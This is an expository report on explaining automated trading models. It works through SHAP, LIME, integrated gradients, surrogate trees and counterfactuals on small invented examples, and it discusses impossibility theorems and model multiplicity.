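# Explaining and Understanding the Decisions of Automated Trading Models

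## Trading models and what it means to understand one

An automated trading model is a computer program that turns market data into forecasts, positions or orders without a person deciding each one. Banks, hedge funds and asset managers use these programs to trade shares, bonds, currencies and futures. The simplest follow rules that a trader wrote down. Many newer ones are neural networks or other machine-learning systems whose rules consist of thousands or millions of fitted numbers, and nobody can tell from reading those numbers what the model will do tomorrow. The field of explainable AI (XAI) addresses this problem with methods that compute reasons for a finished model's decisions and with models simple enough for a person to read. Whether either approach gives investors, managers and supervisors a correct understanding of a trading model is an open question, and the answer depends partly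 on which part of a trading decision needs explaining.

### From data to order

*From Deep Learning to LLMs* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides a strategy that tries to beat the market into data processing, prediction, portfolio optimisation and order execution. A hypothetical example illustrates each step. A $100 million fund already holds $3 million of shares in one company, and its trading model must decide whether to buy more.

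The data include price quotes, which change by the minute or second, and company accounts, which come out every few months. Some funds also use social-media posts or satellite images. The program cleans the data and condenses them into inputs, such as the share's return over the past month. The model uses these inputs to forecast how far the share will outperform the market over the next week, for example by 0.2 per cent.

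A forecast is not yet a decision, because the fund still has to choose an amount. *QuantBench* (2025), a platform for comparing AI methods in quantitative investment, describes mean-variance optimisation as a way to balance return against risk. For a single asset with no other constraints, the method reduces to a short formula:

w = μ / (γσ²)

Here w is the share of the fund to invest, μ the forecast return, σ the volatility (the typical size of the return's swings) and γ a measure of how much the investor dislikes risk. With a weekly volatility of 4 per cent and γ set at 10, the formula gives 0.002 / (10 × 0.0016), or 12.5 per cent of the fund. But the fund's risk limits allow no more than 5 per cent in any one company, so the target drops to $5 million and the fund needs to buy $2 million of shares. A large purchase pushes the price up, so an execution program splits it into smaller orders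 and spreads them over the day. Meanwhile, a monitoring module measures the fund's exposures and can tighten the limits for the next round.

If the forecast had been half as large, at 0.1 per cent, the formula would give 6.25 per cent, the limit would again cut it to 5, and the fund would place the same order. If the forecast stayed at 0.2 per cent but volatility rose to 8.5 per cent, the target would fall to about 2.8 per cent, which is less than the fund already holds, so the program would sell. In both cases, even a perfect explanation of the forecast would leave out what decides the trade.

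*QuantBench* also covers end-to-end models, which go straight from inputs to a position, so there is no separate forecast to inspect.

### Three kinds of trading model

Most of the research covers three kinds of model, which differ in how they learn. A return predictor learns from past examples that each pair a set of inputs with the return that followed. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by acting repeatedly, usually in a simulated market, and adjusting its policy (the rule that maps what it observes to an action) to maximize its cumulative reward. A language-model agent uses a model trained on a very large body of writing to predict how text continues. It takes in news, prices and instructions and produces a trading decision in words.

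The boundaries are loose, and Cao and colleagues note that language models serve as both predictors and agents. In early 2025 they judged practical deployment to be at an early stage. The differences still affect how a model's decisions can be explained. A predictor outputs one number, and one can ask which inputs moved it. An agent's action also depends on what it already holds and on the later rewards that training has tied to each action, so the reason for a purchase today may have little to do with today's price. A language-model agent can give a written reason with each trade, but showing that the reason had anything to do with the trade takes separate evidence.

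### Explanation and understanding

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision that a separate method produces after training, without changing the model. The most common form is an attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it contributed to one output. SHAP, the best-known family of attribution methods, divides credit among the inputs using a principle from game theory. LIME, another popular method, fits a simple surrogate model that imitates the complex one around a single prediction. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the inputs that would have altered the decision. An intrinsically interpretable model, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula with a few terms, needs no post-hoc explanation because its rule is simple enough to follow.

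Researchers disagree on whether "interpretability" and "explainability" mean different things. Yeo, Van Der Heever and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI*, use "interpretability" for how and why a model works and "explainability" for the ability to put its results in human terms. *A Survey of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Financial Time Series Forecasting* (2024) also holds that the terms should be kept separate, while Černevičienė and Kabašinskas (2024), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in finance*, use them interchangeably. Two underlying distinctions matter more than the choice of terms.

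Explanations differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for a single decision, such as a purchase made on Tuesday, while a global explanation describes the model's overall behaviour. Many local explanations do not necessarily make a global one, because they cover only the situations for which someone computed them.

The other distinction is between faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is more faithful the more closely it matches what drove the model's decision, and more plausible the more it convinces people. Suppose a model buys a share because the price rose last month, but the fund's report attributes the purchase to strong earnings. That explanation is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If a model trades on a quirk of the calendar, a faithful explanation of its trades will look like a mistake to an experienced trader. A reader who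 judges explanations by whether they make sense will wrongly accept the first and reject the second.

In this report, a person understands a model if she can predict the position it will take in conditions she has not yet seen and name the change that would reverse it. The fund's manager understands her model if she knows beforehand that halving the forecast would not change the order, but that a jump in volatility would turn buying into selling. She need not know every fitted number, but she must be able to do more than repeat the reasons for past trades. This definition is close to what Yeo and colleagues list as simulatability, a person's ability to work through a model's steps in her head. In a 2020 study, Hase and Bansal likewise asked which explanations help users predict what a model will do. *XForecast* (2024), a paper on plain-language explanations of forecasts, cites that study.

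A person can understand a model even if it performs badly or loses money. *Towards Explainable and Reliable AI in Finance* (2025) accepts that losing trades are unavoidable and still requires a system to reveal its decision rules and how it applied them. Understanding a model is also different from understanding the market. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) examines this confusion in business research, where researchers use explanations of a model to draw conclusions about the data behind it. If an attribution gives interest rates a large weight in a forecast, it describes how the model made that forecast, and share prices may respond to interest rates quite differently.

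### Who needs to know what

*Explainable AI in Finance* (2025), from CFA Institute, the professional body for investment managers, describes what six groups need from explanations. Developers want to find faulty inputs, tune the model and weigh accuracy against readability. Risk managers depend on scenario analysis, which shows how a model behaves under chosen market conditions, and on stress tests, which do the same for extreme or faulty conditions. Traders and portfolio managers need quick visual attributions that explain shifts in exposure. Regulators and compliance officers need traceable documents, records of who was accountable, and measures of fairness. Internal auditors compare the system with human reasoning, and retail customers need short, usable reasons in plain text.

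The list covers finance as a whole, and some of its items, such as fairness measures and a customer's wish to assess her own creditworthiness, concern loan decisions. Someone with savings in an automated fund will rarely ask about a single order. She wants to know what the fund would do in a crash and whether it is still following the strategy she bought. Of the six needs on the list, only the risk managers' is clearly about what a model will do in future.

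Yeo and colleagues make a similar division by scope. In their scheme, end-users need local explanations because they care about the outcome that affects them, while developers and regulators look at the whole model. This fits their example of a rejected credit-card application better than it fits a fund investor, who is an end-user with a question about the whole model. They also report a study by Kuiper and colleagues (2022), who asked banks and supervisory authorities which kinds of information about an AI system they considered necessary. The supervisors chose all of them and the banks only some, a gap that Yeo and colleagues blame for delays in approving new systems.

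These people see an explanation through an explanation interface, which may be a chart, a score or text. According to *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), financial institutions are now experimenting with language models that turn SHAP values and rule outputs into prose for compliance officers and client-facing staff. Prose is easier to read than a bar chart of attributions, but this extra step can also make an explanation more convincing without making it more faithful to the model. The CFA Institute already counts users' uncritical trust in AI outputs among the main obstacles to using explanations well.

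### Why markets make explanation hard

Signals in market data are weak, so a model may fit noise instead, and a faithful explanation of that model will describe the noise. Poor models are also slow to detect from their results. If a model predicts the direction of a share correctly on 52% of days, where guessing would manage 50%, it needs about 2,500 trading days, or ten years, before its record is two standard errors above chance, the usual minimum for ruling out a fluke. Nor can people check the explanation by eye. Anyone can see whether an explanation of an image classifier points to the right object, but nobody can look at a week of prices and see what the right reason to buy would have been.

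Inputs also move together. A share's return over the past month (x₁), for instance, usually rises and falls with its distance from its average price (x₂). In the extreme case, if the two were equal on every day of the historical record, a model that computes x₁, one that computes ½x₁ + ½x₂ and one that computes 2x₁ − x₂ would all have made the same trades. An attribution might credit only the first input, credit both, or count the second against the trade. On a later day when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, the three models would output 1, 0 and 3. Černevičienė and Kabašinskas warn that strong correlations between inputs can make attribution scores inconclusive or contradictory. Trading has the further problem that nobody can tell from the past trades which model they have.

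Inputs that usually move together tend to stop doing so when the market regime changes. A regime is a period in which prices behave in a broadly stable way, such as a calm rise or a turbulent fall. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (García-García and Hidalgo, 2025) lists regime shifts among the features of economic data that can make standard explanation techniques unreliable or economically implausible. An explanation from a calm year describes how the model behaves on data from a calm market. If the firm has retrained the model since then, the explanation describes a rule that is no longer in use.

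Firms also have good reason to keep a strategy's inputs and rules from outsiders, including clients, because the strategy loses value once competitors copy it. This secrecy is in tension with the definition of understanding above, since an explanation good enough to let an investor predict the fund's next position would also let a rival trade ahead of it. Supervisors, unlike the public, can promise confidentiality, so how much a firm can safely explain probably depends on the audience as much for this reason as for any technical one.

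A trading model can also do well by luck. If 1,000 models with no skill each had an even chance of a profitable year, about 31 would be profitable five years in a row. Similarly, a firm that tries many versions of a model on the same historical data and keeps the best may be choosing a lucky one. Cao and colleagues name overfitting, where a model matches past data and then does poorly on new data, as a major challenge for deep learning in this field. An attribution method will produce an equally tidy list of reasons for a lucky model and a skilful one, so a good track record is weak evidence that the reasons are sound.

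### What researchers have mostly used

Weber, Carl and Hinz screened 2,022 articles for *Applications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Finance* and kept 60. These covered both transparent models and post-hoc methods, with researchers recently favouring post-hoc methods. Černevičienė and Kabašinskas reviewed 138 articles on explainable AI in finance from 2005 to 2022. The most common approach, used in about 45 per cent, was to explain a model by the relevance of its inputs, or attribution. Another 18 per cent used simplification, mostly surrogate models, and 15 per cent used local explanations.

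It is less certain how far this carries over to trading. In the same review, 44 per cent of the articles concern credit management, probably in part because the search terms included credit, loans, bankruptcy and portfolio selection but not trading. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Mohsin and Nasim, 2025) puts trading and investment first, with 26.5 per cent of its studies, and reports a heavy dependence on post-hoc methods. This preprint is weak support because it rests on 30 highly cited papers, two of which appear twice in its table, and no whole number of papers out of 30 makes 26.5 per cent. It also counts attention mechanisms as post-hoc, although these are weights that a neural network learns during training.

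The popular tools may not suit the job. *A Hypothesis on Good Practices for AI-based Systems for Financial Time Series* (2023) found their applicability to complex models of financial data rather limited. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems in production, notes that SHAP, LIME and similar methods each explain one prediction at one moment. For the fund's $2 million purchase, such a method could divide the 0.2 per cent forecast among the inputs that produced it, but it would not show the position limit or the level of volatility at which the fund starts to sell.

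## How explanation methods work and what theory says they can show

Each explanation method answers a particular question about a model, and a correct answer can mislead someone who had a different question in mind. This is easy to check with a small invented model that has two inputs, momentum and volatility. Momentum (m) is +1 when the price has been rising and −1 when it has been falling, with equal chance. Volatility is either calm or turbulent, and one day in ten is turbulent, regardless of momentum. In a calm market the model follows the trend, holding 100 × m units of a share. In a turbulent market it bets against the trend at half the size, holding −50 × m units. (A negative holding is a short position, which gains when the price falls.)

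Suppose the market is calm today, momentum is +1 and the model holds 100 units. A manager who sees only the position wants to know why the model holds it.

### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP by borrowing a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the inputs are the team, and the winnings are the gap between today's position and the average position. Each input gets credit for the change it makes when it joins the inputs already known, averaged over every order in which the inputs could join:

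φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

There are n inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. The term v(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S are set to today's values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

Two inputs require only four averages. If the manager knows nothing about the day, the average position is 0, because rising and falling prices cancel. If she knows only that momentum is +1, the average is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−50), or 85. If she knows only that the market is calm, it is 0 again. If she knows both, it is 100.

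Momentum therefore adds 85 when it comes first and 100 when it comes second, which averages 92.5. Volatility adds 0 when it comes first and 15 when it comes second, which averages 7.5. The two credits sum to 100, and both are correct. If the market turned turbulent while momentum stayed the same, the model would sell 150 units and go short, yet a reader who sees volatility's credit of 7.5 may well conclude that volatility hardly matters.

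The figure of 7.5 is small because the method multiplies the size of the switch, 150, by the frequency of turbulence, 0.1, and halves the result. If turbulence came on one day in a hundred, volatility would get 0.75 for a switch of the same size. On a turbulent day with rising prices, the values are 17.5 for momentum and −67.5 for volatility, so the attribution shows the switch, but only after the model has reversed. Analysts often rank a model's inputs by averaging the sizes of their SHAP values over many days, which here gives 85 for momentum and 13.5 for volatility.

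Much of SHAP's standing comes from a uniqueness proof. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one way of dividing the credit meets three conditions: the credits must add up to the output, an absent input must get none, and an input's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, notes that the proof starts from a fixed value function v, and that the choice of v also matters. None of the three conditions concerns what the model would do in a different market.

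Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, since the number of sets doubles with every extra input. Twenty inputs make about a million sets, so software usually estimates the values. For an agent, Shapley values can divide up the probability that it takes an action, the reward it can expect from that point on, or an estimate of that reward. An input that determines whether a trading agent buys now or an hour later might barely affect its expected profit, so it would get a lot of credit for the action and little for the reward. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains additional networks to approximate all three kinds of explanation. The explanations then come from fitted models, which have their own errors and have to be updated whenever the agent's policy changes.

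### Two identical signals

The averages v(S) require a rule for filling in the inputs outside S. When inputs move together, the rule can decide the answer.

Suppose a second model receives two signals that have always been equal, either both +1 or both −1, with equal chance. The model uses only the first signal, holding 100 units when it is +1 and −100 units when it is −1. Today both signals are +1.

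*Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* describes the two usual conventions for filling in missing inputs. The interventional convention fills them in without regard to the known inputs. If the manager knows only the second signal, the first is as likely to be −1 as +1, and the average position is 0. Learning the second signal never changes the average, so the first signal gets a credit of 100 and the second gets 0. The conditional convention fills in the missing input from days that match the known one. On every day when the second signal was +1, the first was too, so either signal alone brings the average to 100. Whichever signal is learned first gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each signal 50.

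Both pairs are exact Shapley values. The interventional pair shows which inputs the program uses. A developer who wants to know what happens if the second data feed fails needs this pair, because the conditional values would lead her to guard a feed that the model ignores. The conditional pair shows how informative each signal is about the position. Its values are split evenly because an outsider could use either signal equally well to guess the position.

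The interventional convention also has a drawback, because it runs the model on input combinations, such as +1 and −1, that have never occurred. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that the most widely used SHAP software works this way. They also show that when two inputs are always equal, changing a model's output on combinations where they differ can change the SHAP values without changing any prediction on real data.

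For a trading model this dependence is partly an advantage, because signals that have always agreed may later diverge. The three earlier models, which compute x₁, ½x₁ + ½x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂, show why. On a day when both inputs are 1 (and both average zero), the interventional values are 1 and 0 for the first model, ½ and ½ for the second, and 2 and −1 for the third. The conditional values are ½ and ½ for all three. Only the interventional values distinguish the models, which would behave differently if the inputs diverged. The distinction is this clean because the models are linear, and it is not guaranteed for more flexible models.

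Part of the difficulty is that most models never learn what a missing input means. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) train a language model on text with some words masked, so that it learns to process missing inputs. They work for Guide Labs, which develops the model, and their results concern language. A trading model trained only on complete records has not been trained to process missing inputs.

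### LIME and integrated gradients

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which looks for the simple model that best approximates the trading model near today's inputs. LIME creates variants of those inputs, runs the trading model on each one, gives more weight to the variants closest to today's, and fits a simple model, usually linear, to the results. The simple model's coefficients are the explanation.

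The calm/turbulent model has only four possible conditions, so a simplified version of LIME is easy to work by hand. Suppose a variant that differs from today in one input has weight w and the variant that differs in both has weight w². If w is close to zero, only today and its two nearest neighbours count. The fitted line then shows a drop of 200 units when momentum turns negative and a drop of 150 when the market turns turbulent, which describes the model very well. If w is 1, all four conditions count equally and the drops are 50 and 0. Volatility disappears from the explanation because turbulence lowers the position by 150 when prices are rising and raises it by 150 when they are falling, and a straight line averages the two. The person running LIME chooses the width of the neighbourhood, which sets w, often by leaving the software's default in place.

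Integrated gradients, a method for neural networks, answers yet another question: if the inputs moved in a straight line from some baseline to today's values, how much of the change in output would come from each? Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced it. The formula is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt

where x holds today's inputs, b the baseline inputs and f the model, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at today. The integral averages the model's sensitivity to input i along the way.

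The method needs a model whose output changes smoothly, so let turbulence u run from 0 (calm) to 1 (turbulent) and write the position as 100m(1 − 1.5u). This gives the same positions as before at both ends. Suppose the baseline is neutral momentum in a calm market, where m and u are both 0. Turbulence does not change between this baseline and today, so the method attributes 100 to momentum and 0 to volatility.

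A baseline of neutral momentum and a turbulent market gives very different credits. At a fraction t of the way along, m is t and u is 1 − t. The sensitivity to momentum is 100(1.5t − 0.5), which averages 25, so momentum gets +25. The sensitivity to turbulence is −150t, which averages −75, and turbulence falls by 1 along the way, so volatility gets +75. If the baseline is the average day, with m at 0 and u at 0.1, the credits are 92.5 and 7.5, the same as the Shapley values. All three pairs add up to 100. The first baseline compares the decision with having no trend to follow, and the turbulent one compares it with a trendless crisis. A manager cannot interpret the credits without knowing which baseline was used.

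Sundararajan and colleagues also derived their method, integrated gradients, from axioms. One of them, sensitivity, requires that an input get some credit if changing it alone from its baseline value changes the output. Another, implementation invariance, requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later researchers found counterexamples to the original claim that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to satisfy the axioms. The paper gives four sets of axioms that do single it out. These proofs establish which formula to use once someone has chosen a baseline, but changing the baseline moved volatility's credit from 0 to 75.

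### Surrogate trees and counterfactuals

A surrogate tree is a short list of if-then rules that reproduces the whole model's decisions as closely as possible. To build one, an analyst records the model's positions over many days and fits a decision tree to those positions instead of to market returns. She then interprets the tree in place of the model.

A tree fitted to the calm/turbulent model with only one split allowed will split on momentum, holding 85 units when prices are rising and −85 when they are falling. It matches the direction of the model's position on 90 per cent of days but gets it wrong on every turbulent day. Adding a second level of splits, on volatility, reproduces the model perfectly. But if the analyst's record covers only calm days, even the deepest tree will leave volatility out and still match the model perfectly on that record. Agreement between a surrogate and its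 model is therefore worth little unless the analyst measures it in the conditions she cares about.

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have reversed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) describe the ideal counterfactual as the smallest such change, or the "closest possible world". They add that several different counterfactuals are often more informative than the single closest one, and that the right measure of closeness depends on the case.

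The toy model confirms them. Today's long position would turn short if momentum became negative or if the market became turbulent, and each is a change in one input. A program that stops at the first answer might return only momentum, and the manager would learn nothing about the turbulence switch. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) sets out a procedure that finds all the equally close changes and reports them together. Here it would return "if momentum were negative or the market turbulent, the position would be short", which is very close to what the manager needs. The procedure requires a complete search through the smallest sets of changes, which becomes computationally demanding as the number of inputs grows. Most real inputs are also continuous, so someone has to decide how large a rise in volatility counts as equal to a given fall in momentum.

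Günther and colleagues distinguish strong from weak counterfactuals. A strong counterfactual comes with a guarantee that no smaller change to the inputs would alter the decision, so it defines a region around the current inputs in which the decision stays the same. A weak counterfactual is any point where the decision differs, without that guarantee. Practical software produces weak counterfactuals because it only searches locally for a nearby point. If a fund uses such a search to report that "the model would sell if volatility reached 30 per cent", the model may also sell at 22 per cent.

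### The impossibility theorems

In the examples so far, readers go wrong by using a correct number to answer the wrong question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves the stronger result that, for certain questions, no way of interpreting the numbers is reliable.

Their theorems cover attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between today's output and the baseline output. It is linear if its attribution for a sum of models equals the sum of its attributions for the individual models. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The questions concern how the model behaves near today's inputs, such as whether its output would rise or fall if one input rose slightly, or whether it responds to that input at all.

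To illustrate the argument, suppose two models each have a single input, a signal s that ranges evenly between −1 and 1. Model A holds 200s units. Model B builds its position faster, reaching 120 units at s = 0.4, and then takes profits, selling 20 units for every further 0.1; it does the same in reverse for negative signals. Both models hold 0 units on average and 100 when the signal is 0.5, so completeness requires an attribution of 100 to the signal in both cases. If the signal strengthens to 0.6, however, A will hold 120 units and B will hold 80. A manager who uses the attribution to predict whether the position will grow or shrink must make the same prediction for both models, so she will be right about only one of them, which is no better than chance. Linearity extends the argument to models that add up several such terms.

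The result assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions like B, which bend one way near today's inputs and make up the difference elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The result also assumes that the baseline includes inputs outside this neighbourhood, where such functions can make up the difference. The theorems show that a method can fail to do better than guessing, but not that it fails on every model. How often attributions are wrong in practice has to be measured.

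The theorems also do not rule out every kind of explanation. The slope of the model at s = 0.5 is +200 for A and −200 for B, so a plain gradient gives the right answer for a small change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend an even simpler method, in which the user states her question precisely and then runs the model on the relevant inputs. For the calm/turbulent model, a single run with volatility set to turbulent would reveal the switch.

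*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives an impossibility result that uses very simple functions and a single group of correlated inputs, which suggests that the trouble is not confined to models with strange shapes. It also proposes assigning credit to groups of inputs instead of to each one. That works well for the two identical signals, since the pair gets 100 under either Shapley convention and there is no need to decide how to split it. Momentum and volatility would also get 100 as a group. This does not reveal the switch, but it avoids suggesting that volatility accounts for only 7.5 units.

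### How much one explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues ask how much more a reader knows about a model after seeing an explanation than before. They assume that she already knows the model's type, for example a decision tree with at most three levels. She can use today's position to rule out every model of that type that would have taken a different one, and the explanation may let her rule out more.

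They call an explanation informative if the models that remain form a less complex set than before. They measure this with Rademacher complexity, which captures how well the functions in a set can match labels assigned by tossing a coin. If the remaining models can match random labels as well as before, the explanation has put no useful limit on what the model does elsewhere. It may still have excluded a few candidates, in which case they call it non-trivial but not informative.

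By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. A deep tree can divide the range of inputs into boxes so small that its behaviour at other points can vary freely while the averages that SHAP uses stay the same. A tree of limited depth has too few boxes for this, so SHAP is informative about it. Gradients are also uninformative about differentiable functions in general, because the slope can be completely different at a nearby point, but they become informative if there are limits on how steep the function is and how fast its slope changes. Strong counterfactuals are informative because each one covers a whole region, while weak ones are uninformative for large classes of models.

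The calm/turbulent model shows how much an exact explanation can leave open. Suppose a rival model holds 100 units when prices are rising in a calm market, 80 when they are rising in a turbulent one, and −90 whenever they are falling. Its average position is also 0. The average is 90 when momentum is +1 and 5 when the market is calm. The Shapley values for today are therefore ½(90 + 95) = 92.5 for momentum and ½(5 + 10) = 7.5 for volatility, exactly as for the original model. Both models hold the same position today, with the same attributions, but when prices fall in a turbulent market, the original buys 50 units and the rival is short 90.

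Shapley values cannot determine the unknown averages they are calculated from, because there are fewer values than averages. A model with two inputs has two Shapley values and three unknown averages, while one with 20 inputs has 20 values and more than a million unknown averages.

Extra knowledge about the model can close the gap. Suppose the manager knows how often turbulence occurs and has been assured that the model treats rising and falling prices symmetrically, so that its position changes sign whenever momentum does. Volatility's credit today then equals 5 − p/20, where p is the model's position in a turbulent rise. A credit of 7.5 means that p is −50, so the manager can recover the whole rule from one attribution. Günther and colleagues likewise argue that local explanations in their current form are unsuitable for audits and regulation unless the developer also vouches that the model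 is simple, or that the explanation stays stable across a region around the case. Few trading firms could easily promise either for a large neural network, and a supervisor would have to check the promise separately.

### The case for a narrower question

A defender of these methods can reply that a local explanation is meant to account for one decision, not to reconstruct the model. Lundberg and Lee's method divides the difference between today's position and a stated average exactly among the inputs. For a model that adds up one term per input, interventional SHAP recovers each term's contribution, and for a linear model, LIME recovers the coefficients. Similarly, a company's accounts can correctly divide its profit among its divisions without predicting what would happen if one of them closed.

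Günther and colleagues anticipate this objection. They observe that every practical method probes the model at inputs other than today's, so the explanation depends on the model's behaviour there. The explanation therefore narrows the set of models that could have produced it. They also doubt that anyone could judge an explanation method by considering each explanation in isolation.

The defence seems right for some of the uses to which a trading firm might put these tools. Interventional SHAP, computed exactly, gives no credit to an input that the model ignores. If a column that should be irrelevant, such as a record number, gets any credit, the model uses it and the developer has found a fault. However, an input can get little or no credit and still control the position, as volatility did under LIME with equal weights and under integrated gradients with a calm baseline. A risk manager can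 also use attributions to reconcile yesterday's change in exposure with yesterday's change in inputs. But the defence does not extend to forecasting, because the narrower question leaves out what the model will do in conditions it has not yet met. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has gone further and called for an end to post-hoc explanations in high-stakes decisions.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

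Even a perfect explanation of one model does not explain why the firm uses it rather than another that predicts just as well. Model multiplicity, also known as the Rashomon effect, occurs when many models are equally accurate but reach their predictions in different ways. The three models built on x₁ and x₂ are a simple example. Multiplicity is likely in finance because signals are weak, so differences in accuracy between candidate models are often too small to distinguish from luck.

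The effect is clearest when a firm retrains its model. Suppose a fund fits the same type of network to nearly the same data each month, starting from random initial values. Two of the inputs are almost identical, and which one the network relies on depends on chance. In the March report, short-term momentum is listed as the main reason for the fund's purchases, and in the April report, it is distance from the average price. Both reports may be entirely faithful, and performance has not changed, but an investor who reads them will reasonably think that the fund has changed its strategy.

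*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) presents a proof that no ranking of inputs can be faithful to the model, stable, and complete when inputs are collinear, meaning that one can be computed from the others by a linear formula. The researchers find that for a collinear pair, which input ranks higher is as random as a coin flip. All three are independent researchers, and their preprint needs outside scrutiny. They checked the mathematics with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, which confirms that the conclusions follow from the definitions but not that the definitions suit the way analysts use rankings. They propose averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models, so that near-identical inputs receive roughly equal values. The average gives a steadier account of what the data support but less directly describes the single model that places the fund's orders,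 which may well depend on one of the two inputs and fail if that input breaks.

Multiplicity also gives a firm some choice over the reasons it reports, because it can pick whichever of several equally accurate models has the attributions clients will like best. More generally, people who build models or compute their explanations can make those explanations look harmless.

### From the model to the market

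Investors and researchers often also want to learn from a successful model what moves prices. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation are not enough for this, even when both are perfect. They write about science in general and include economics among the fields where researchers commonly try to learn from models in this way.

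They argue that passing both the reliability and faithfulness checks does not show whether the model gets its answers in the same way the world produces its outcomes. Reliability compares the model's predictions with those outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model, so neither check tests how the outcomes come about. Raising either standard does not help, because making these two comparisons more precise does not add a comparison between the model's process and the world's.

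Oh and Jin discuss three cases. In the first, a real one, neural networks learned to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays. Faithful explanations showed that the networks relied partly on the films' left/right markers, which differed between the sources of the positive and negative images. The networks lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals. In the second case, the misleading feature is correlated with the outcome in every population that anyone can test, so a model that uses it passes every check. In the third, the model's output matches the world on every possible input, but the model computes it by a different process.

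The second case applies readily to markets. A model might buy shares in the last days of each month and profit because pension contributions arrive then and push prices up. One version of the model uses the calendar date and another uses a measure of the money coming in. As long as the contributions keep arriving at the same time of month, the two versions make identical trades. A faithful explanation of the first version would name the date as the reason for its trades, although the date itself has no effect on prices. The two versions could be told apart only in a period when contributions arrived at a different time, and a researcher would have to know about the contributions before she thought of looking for one.

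Explanations can also point to inputs that carry no information about the outcome by themselves, known as suppressors. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews research showing that SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals all assign importance to suppressors. Suppose a share rose 3 per cent on a day when the market rose 2, and a model uses the difference of 1 per cent, the part specific to the company, to forecast how the share will do against the market. If both inputs average zero, the interventional Shapley values are 3 for the share's return and −2 for the market's. The market's return may be unrelated to the outcome, but it gets a large attribution because the model subtracts it to remove noise from the share's return. The attribution describes the model's calculation faithfully, but it doesn't show that a rising market is bad for the share.

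Oh and Jin consider the reply that a designer could build known causes into the model from the start, so that a faithful explanation has to describe the real mechanism. They accept that this can work, but the knowledge then comes from the designer rather than the explanation. They defend a weaker use of these tools, in which an explanation suggests a hypothesis about how the market might work. They think even this use needs outside support, such as established theory, evidence from systems that people already understand, or a test on the phenomenon itself.

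A manager can predict her model's next position without such a theory, but she needs one to judge whether the position will make money, because that depends on whether the cause of past profits still operates. Oh and Jin also assume, for the sake of argument, that the model is known to be reliable, but a trading record may take years to establish that.

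## Tests of explanations where the right answer is known

The impossibility theorems show that attributions can fail, but not how often they do. Measuring that requires cases where the right answer is known, and real markets rarely supply any. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (Uddin and Aziz, 2026) cites a review by Zafar and Wu, who found that over 80 per cent of papers on explainable fraud detection used the model's predictive performance as a stand-in for the quality of its explanations. A model can predict well and still come with a wrong explanation, so predictive performance is very weak evidence that the explanations are right.

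### Planting causes and deleting inputs

Researchers mainly use two designs. In the first, a synthetic-data test, the experimenter invents a market. Suppose her formula makes a share's return depend on the company's earnings, investors' mood and some noise. A good mood also raises trading volume, so volume moves with returns without affecting them. She generates thousands of days of data from the formula, trains a model on them, computes attributions and counts how often they rank earnings above volume. The weakness of this design is that she knows the formula behind the data but not the rule the model learned from it.

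A deletion test doesn't require the causes to be known, so it works on real models and real data. The experimenter replaces the inputs that an explanation ranks highest with a neutral value, usually each input's average, and runs the model again. If the ranking is right, the output should change more than when random or low-ranked inputs are replaced. The model's own response is the known answer. Some researchers also run the test in reverse, keeping only the top-ranked inputs and checking that the output stays roughly the same.

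A deletion test checks an explanation against one particular change in each input, and risk managers usually worry about much larger changes. The smooth version of the calm/turbulent model, 100m(1 − 1.5u), holds 100 units today. Replacing momentum (m) with its average of 0 takes the position to 0, while replacing turbulence (u) with its average of 0.1 takes it only to 85. The Shapley values of 92.5 and 7.5 rank the two inputs in the same order, so SHAP passes. But the test replaced a calm market with an almost calm one, so it did not check the explanation in the turbulent market where the model goes short.

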